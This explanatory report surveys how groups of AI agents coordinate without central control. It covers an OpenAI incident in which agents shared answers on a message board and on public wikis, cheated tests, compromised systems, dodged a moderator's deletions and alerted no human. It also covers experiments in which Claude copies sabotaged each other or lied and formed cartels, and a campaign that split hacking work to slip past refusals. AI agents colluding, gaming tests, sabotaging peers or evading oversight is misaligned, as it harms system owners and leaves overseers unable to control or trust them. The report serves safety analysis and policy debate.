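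A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. OpenAI quotes two more that read the board and decided not to take part. Those decisions appear in the agents' private reasoning, and an agent that leaves without posting gives the others no example to follow. Another agent declined publicly, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Neither account describes widespread refusals after any of these cases.

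None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to contact anyone, though they didn't look for one. Some posted on the board instead. For instance, an agent that found an exposed security key asked the other agents for urgent containment. It treated the group as the proper authority, although the group included the agents responsible for the problem.

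### Copies of one model, trained to collaborate

About 95% of the agents ran a single internal research model, and nearly all the others ran OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model can often interpret each other's messages with little explanation. The first request on the board was so short that an outsider might not have understood it, yet other agents soon responded to messages like it. Agents from different developers would probably find it harder to understand each other, and those with conflicting goals would have less reason to help each other.

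Training had also favoured collaboration. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it teaches models to share work through an official tool. When it reviewed the training of the model behind most of the incident, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised a way to communicate. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and serious cases became much more common during one training run. These agents' readiness to help strangers is therefore poor evidence of how agents trained differently would behave.

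OpenAI names three other causes: a tendency to cheat for higher scores, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and a willingness to adopt other agents' goals. It presents the incident as both a rare combination of circumstances and a warning. In later tests, running the models with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public product could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI plans to train models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

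The analysis has weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of it because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, even though agents running the same model had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The researchers warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. Agents had also altered small parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

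Incomplete coverage is less of a worry, because the researchers traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their writers and concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Quoted exchanges and message counts are therefore fairly strong evidence of how the agents organised themselves, but the classification of motives is weaker evidence.

### Who set the terms of the investigation

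OpenAI agreed the seven questions with the researchers, chose the dates, and could remove non-public information from their report. The official period began on June 26, but almost all the data came from July 7 or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The researchers also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including for its own staff.

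Critics argue that a company shouldn't have this much power over an investigation of itself. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging them from inviting outside researchers. But they stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they point out. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them about 1,200 transcripts on their last visit, after they had complained of gaps.

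Other criticism concerns OpenAI's own conduct. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May but did not intervene or tell senior managers. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to early signals.

### Agents on public websites

In September 2026, outside researchers found that agents had also been using public websites to communicate. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, credits the first discovery to Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. On one German wiki, agents using about 3,700 names posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). An agent can choose more than one name, so the number of agents may differ from the number of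 names.

The researchers soon found similar activity on at least twelve more sites. They think a separate group of agents was responsible, because the agents on these sites had permission to browse the web (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*). On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made almost 30 edits to help each other with their tasks. On text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a single question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

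These cases suggest that the July board wasn't a unique accident. Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other* describes similar behaviour by another developer's models. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, separate agents, most of them running Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public code repository into a shared message board. Such messages are good evidence that agents shared answers, but much weaker evidence of who led them or why they cooperated, because outsiders can't read the agents' private reasoning or see which requests they declined.

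### A network with many owners

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is closer to a decentralised network in which agents have different owners. Its agents can post and reply, but the site gives them no common task. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities, and enforced those norms on others. Like the agents on OpenAI's board, they did this without a commander.

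The agents were much worse at working together. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 Moltbook agents. Agents that worked on tasks together scored 0.88 standard deviations below a single-agent baseline. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, about 81% of single-agent results would beat the average joint result. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites another study of Moltbook in which only 6.7% of cooperative tasks succeeded.

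Humans may have written some of what these studies measured. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with the right access key could post in an agent's name, and people had produced or invented several of the posts that made the site famous. Moltbook is therefore a doubtful source on how agents behave on their own. The poor results on joint tasks are still hard to dismiss, since there is no obvious reason human involvement would make agents look worse at cooperating.

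*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that a shared task explains the difference. Agents on OpenAI's board had a difficult problem that mattered to all of them, while those on Moltbook had nothing they needed to achieve together. This is probably part of the explanation, but OpenAI's agents also ran almost entirely on one model, had training that rewarded collaboration, and could work for days on large budgets. Giving agents from many owners a common task would test the idea more directly. If they still cooperated badly, the success of OpenAI's agents would be due more to their similarity or training than to their shared goal.

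## Does the lack of central control make groups of AI agents safer?

An agent that can't command its peers has to persuade them to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or report it. Some people who debate the long-term risks of AI find this reassuring. They doubt that AI systems will ever unite against humans, because the systems will come from competing companies, serve different owners and pursue different goals. Critics reply that agents can do harm together without a commander, and that without central control, well-behaved agents can't restrain a dangerous one.

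### How division could protect people

Optimists argue that wealth, company revenue and military strength are all very unequally distributed, but one party rarely holds more than, say, 80% of the total. If AI systems follow this pattern, a system that tried to take over would face others of comparable strength. Most of them would probably gain more from trade and law than from a fight they might lose. An agent that learned of a takeover plan could also report it to humans for a reward, and human courts and contracts make such an offer believable.

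The critics point out that rival European powers fought each other but still made deals that harmed their native allies. Informers would help only if humans offered the reward and could tell which of several AI factions was telling the truth. The optimists also expect agents to gradually get better at coordinating, which would give people time to notice and respond. But people noticed climate change decades ago and have still struggled to agree on a response.

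Dividing control among agents can make a group safer when a harmful plan needs many of them and they decide independently. Suppose a plan needs six of ten agents, and each independently has a 10% chance of going along with it. The chance that at least six do so is about 0.015%, or one in 6,800. If all ten always decide alike, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single agent. If the plan needs only one willing agent, the chance that at least one of ten independent agents is willing is 65%, so adding agents makes the group more dangerous.

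### Plans that need no agreement

Agents can also contribute to a plan without knowing it exists. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. One part of the system split the work into harmless-looking tasks, and other copies of Claude carried them out. A copy that would have refused the whole job had no reason to refuse its own piece, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the pattern. Humans directed this campaign, so it wasn't a decentralised network, but it shows that dividing work among many agents can remove the protection their ability to refuse provides.

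Anderson concludes that safety often doesn't carry over from single agents to groups. For example, he cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does.

### When copies act alike

Optimists argue that copies of one model won't necessarily behave as a single agent, because developers adapt models for different uses and a copy may care about its own task rather than another copy's. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) supports this argument. Three copies of the same Claude model had instructions to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts, running scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguising malicious code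 as another agent's work.

Copies of the same model with similar instructions, however, can make the same choice without discussing it. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their separate versions of the code. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and often run different models.

Anderson warns that one feature of a shared environment, such as misleading text in a company's code, could make many agents misbehave at once, even without a long-term plan or a signal from a leader. He also considers the risk of bad ideas spreading from agent to agent, but cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that this risk is currently easy to reduce.

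*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* goes further, claiming that very capable AIs with different goals could ally even if humans prevented them from communicating. Each would know that they would all gain from a deal against humanity, and could predict that the others, reasoning the same way, would keep to it. Such a deal depends on very accurate predictions and on similar reasoning leading to cooperation, which it doesn't reliably do in present agents. In an Anthropic experiment, agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents could talk to each other and all settled on the same strategy, but it led them to betray each other at the same time. This is weak evidence about much more capable systems, but it shows that thinking alike isn't enough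 to produce an alliance.

### Collusion, conflict and miscoordination

Whether decentralisation makes groups of AI agents safer depends on the kind of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, for example between competing sellers.

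Making it harder for agents to cooperate should reduce collusion, but it can make the other two failures worse. The three Claude copies on the shared server would have caused less damage if they had coordinated earlier. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents that faithfully serve their owners can still end up in conflict, because the owners want different things. They also say that their report almost entirely leaves out the possible benefits of decentralisation, such as greater robustness and a wider distribution of power, so it isn't a full assessment.

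Maurice Chiodo, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that the greatest threat from advanced AI may be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" rather than one superintelligent system. Mint reported in September 2026 that he was reacting to messages OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. The wiki's moderator could delete pages but had no control over the agents that wrote them. When the moderator began deleting pages in June, an agent noticed that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and directed the others to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

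The messages can't show that a swarm is more dangerous than a single, far more capable system, which nobody has observed.

It is also unclear how much agents gain by working together. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the small units of text that models work with. Agents working separately, each assigned a section of code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside those sections. Within them, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Anderson argues that coordination matters more in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent can use another's discovery to decide where to look.

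He also expects uncontrolled groups to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others. The July 2026 incident offers little support for this, since the agents kept pursuing the modest goal of passing their test.

### Why restraint is hard too

A well-behaved agent may recognise a harmful plan and still be unable to stop it. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, some agents refused to escalate. If all but one gave up, the remaining agent could do as it liked, so the least restrained agent benefited from the others' restraint.

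More capable agents often found a better solution. In 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In some runs, agents running the Mythos models locked the others out, then reversed this to make peace. This ends well only if the agent that wins control is willing to give it up.

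Giving every agent the power to stop the others would therefore help the bad ones as well as the good. Designers could instead make it easy to pause an action and hard to start one. Reid and colleagues recommend borrowing a rule from human organisations, under which nobody can both start and approve an action with serious consequences. Suppose any of ten agents can pause a large payment, but only a human can release it. A well-behaved agent can then stop a theft, while a malicious one can only cause a delay. Frequent delays would be expensive, however, and the safeguard works only if at least one agent objects, whereas none of the agents in the July incident alerted a human.

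### Counting the possible pairs

Larger networks also have more encounters that could go wrong. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives the example of two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. One seller's software set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they multiplied the prices by about 1.266 (0.9963 × 1.270589) every full cycle. At one cycle a day, the price of a book about flies eventually passed $23 million.

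In a network of n agents, each can interact with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The table compares this with the number of pairs if each agent interacts with only five others, and with the number of possible groups of three.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Pairs if each agent deals with five others | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
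| 10 | 45 | 25 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 250 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2,500 | 166,167,000 |

Ten times as many agents make about a hundred times as many possible pairs. But counting every possible pair overstates the risk if most agents never meet. If each agent has only five partners, ten times as many agents make only ten times as many pairs. Many pairs are also near-duplicates. If 1,000 agents doing the same job run on three models between them, there are only six combinations of models to test, three with matching models and three with different ones. Chiodo and Müller acknowledge that interactions don't all add the same risk.

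Counting pairs of agents can also miss dangers that involve more than two agents. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. The agents flooded it with requests, up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. No single pair of agents caused the flood. A message board also lets one post reach every reader without any agent contacting another directly.

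Chiodo and Müller use the formula to argue that if regulators deal with 70% of systems, they have dealt with 91% of the collisions, because only 9% of the possible pairs consist entirely of systems that regulators have missed. This assumes that one well-regulated member is enough to make a pair safe. It was enough for the booksellers, because the price would have stopped rising if either had switched off its software, but it isn't enough when a careful agent meets one that is trying to deceive it. If both members need regulation, covering 70% of systems makes only 49% of pairs safe.

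### Testing whole groups

Developers could look for these failures before release by testing groups of several sizes. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared version fell steeply as the teams grew. A test with only ten agents would have missed much of the problem, just as Flint and colleagues found preferences in large groups that were not visible in small ones. Anthropic also tried naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take its assignments, but this made little difference. The games were bad under every arrangement, so the task may have been a poor test of leadership.

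Such tests are rare. According to Anderson, the safety documents that developers publish with new models contained only one established group test in August 2026, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5. Tests that combine different companies' agents are harder to arrange. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in 2025 that no framework required or even enabled AI companies to run them, and proposed neutral test environments. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* suggests that companies should publish the results in a multi-agent version of those safety documents, and that governments may have to require this because companies are reluctant to share data.

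A company can test its agent against imitations of the agents it expects to meet, but the imitations may behave differently from the real ones. Reid and colleagues add that test results go out of date. For example, a booking agent that passes a test against a few rivals may face dozens six months later. Tests also can't show that an agent lacks an ability it has a reason to hide.

### Mixing models

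Using several models should make the agents less likely to all fail together. Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor too. But different models still share many mistakes, and an organisation on an open network can't check which models other people's agents use.

A mixed group may also include a model that is easier to fool. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Replacing some copies of the strongest model with weaker ones would reduce shared mistakes but add members that are easier to fool.

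Training agents to resist manipulation could help, but it can also make them treat others worse. Anderson describes Claude models that lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training against hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of the training for Opus 4.8.

### Identities and permissions

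Verified identities that name the person or company responsible for each agent would make Sybil attacks harder. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a limited version in Australia that lets shops and banks recognise when an agent is buying something for a cardholder.

No widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents in general. Reid and colleagues compare the problem with website security, which improved greatly once Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Nobody has both the authority and the funding to do the same for agents. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Credentials can expire quickly instead, but that is awkward for agents that run for months. An identity also shows who is responsible for an agent without making the agent behave well. For example, the agents on OpenAI's message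 board would all have had valid credentials from OpenAI.

Limited permissions reduce the damage that an agent can do, whoever owns it. They work best for narrow jobs, such as processing insurance claims. A general assistant loses much of its usefulness if it can't act without asking. Limits can also fail if an agent doesn't check whether they have changed. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.

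Someone also has to consider what the agents can do together. If one agent can read customer records and another can send emails, a message between them may be enough to leak the records, although neither could leak them alone.

### Registers, licences and automatic shutoffs

Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of what each important system does, who controls it and where it operates. Registration would be mandatory only for the largest or riskiest systems, because a complete register would be unworkable and companies would object to revealing trade secrets. Developers would also need a licence, which they could lose if their systems caused harm. Chiodo and Müller think licences would be cheap enough to require for small systems too, which the register would not cover.

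These measures would help people who don't know which other systems theirs will interact with. They would have helped much less in July, when OpenAI already knew which models it was running but didn't know that the models had found a way to communicate. Licences also do little to restrain someone who runs a downloaded model anonymously.

Registers and licences act too slowly to stop a harmful interaction once it has begun, so Chiodo and Müller also want automatic shutoffs. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in about 45 minutes. It was trading roughly $29 million a minute, so a limit of $1 million a minute would have stopped it almost immediately. Such a shutoff won't catch harm that builds slowly or looks like normal activity. It can also cause problems. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a hypothetical outage in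 2028 during which companies' agents rush to rent replacement servers. Agents at other cloud firms mistake the demand for an attack and lock out new customers, which spreads the disruption.

A company can halt its own agents. OpenAI briefly paused some of its model training in the summer of 2026 to add safety measures, according to Mint. Reid and colleagues found no comparable way to halt a failure that spreads across many companies' systems. No standards body had brought the operators together to plan a joint halt, and it was unclear whether an operator that triggered one would have legal protection.
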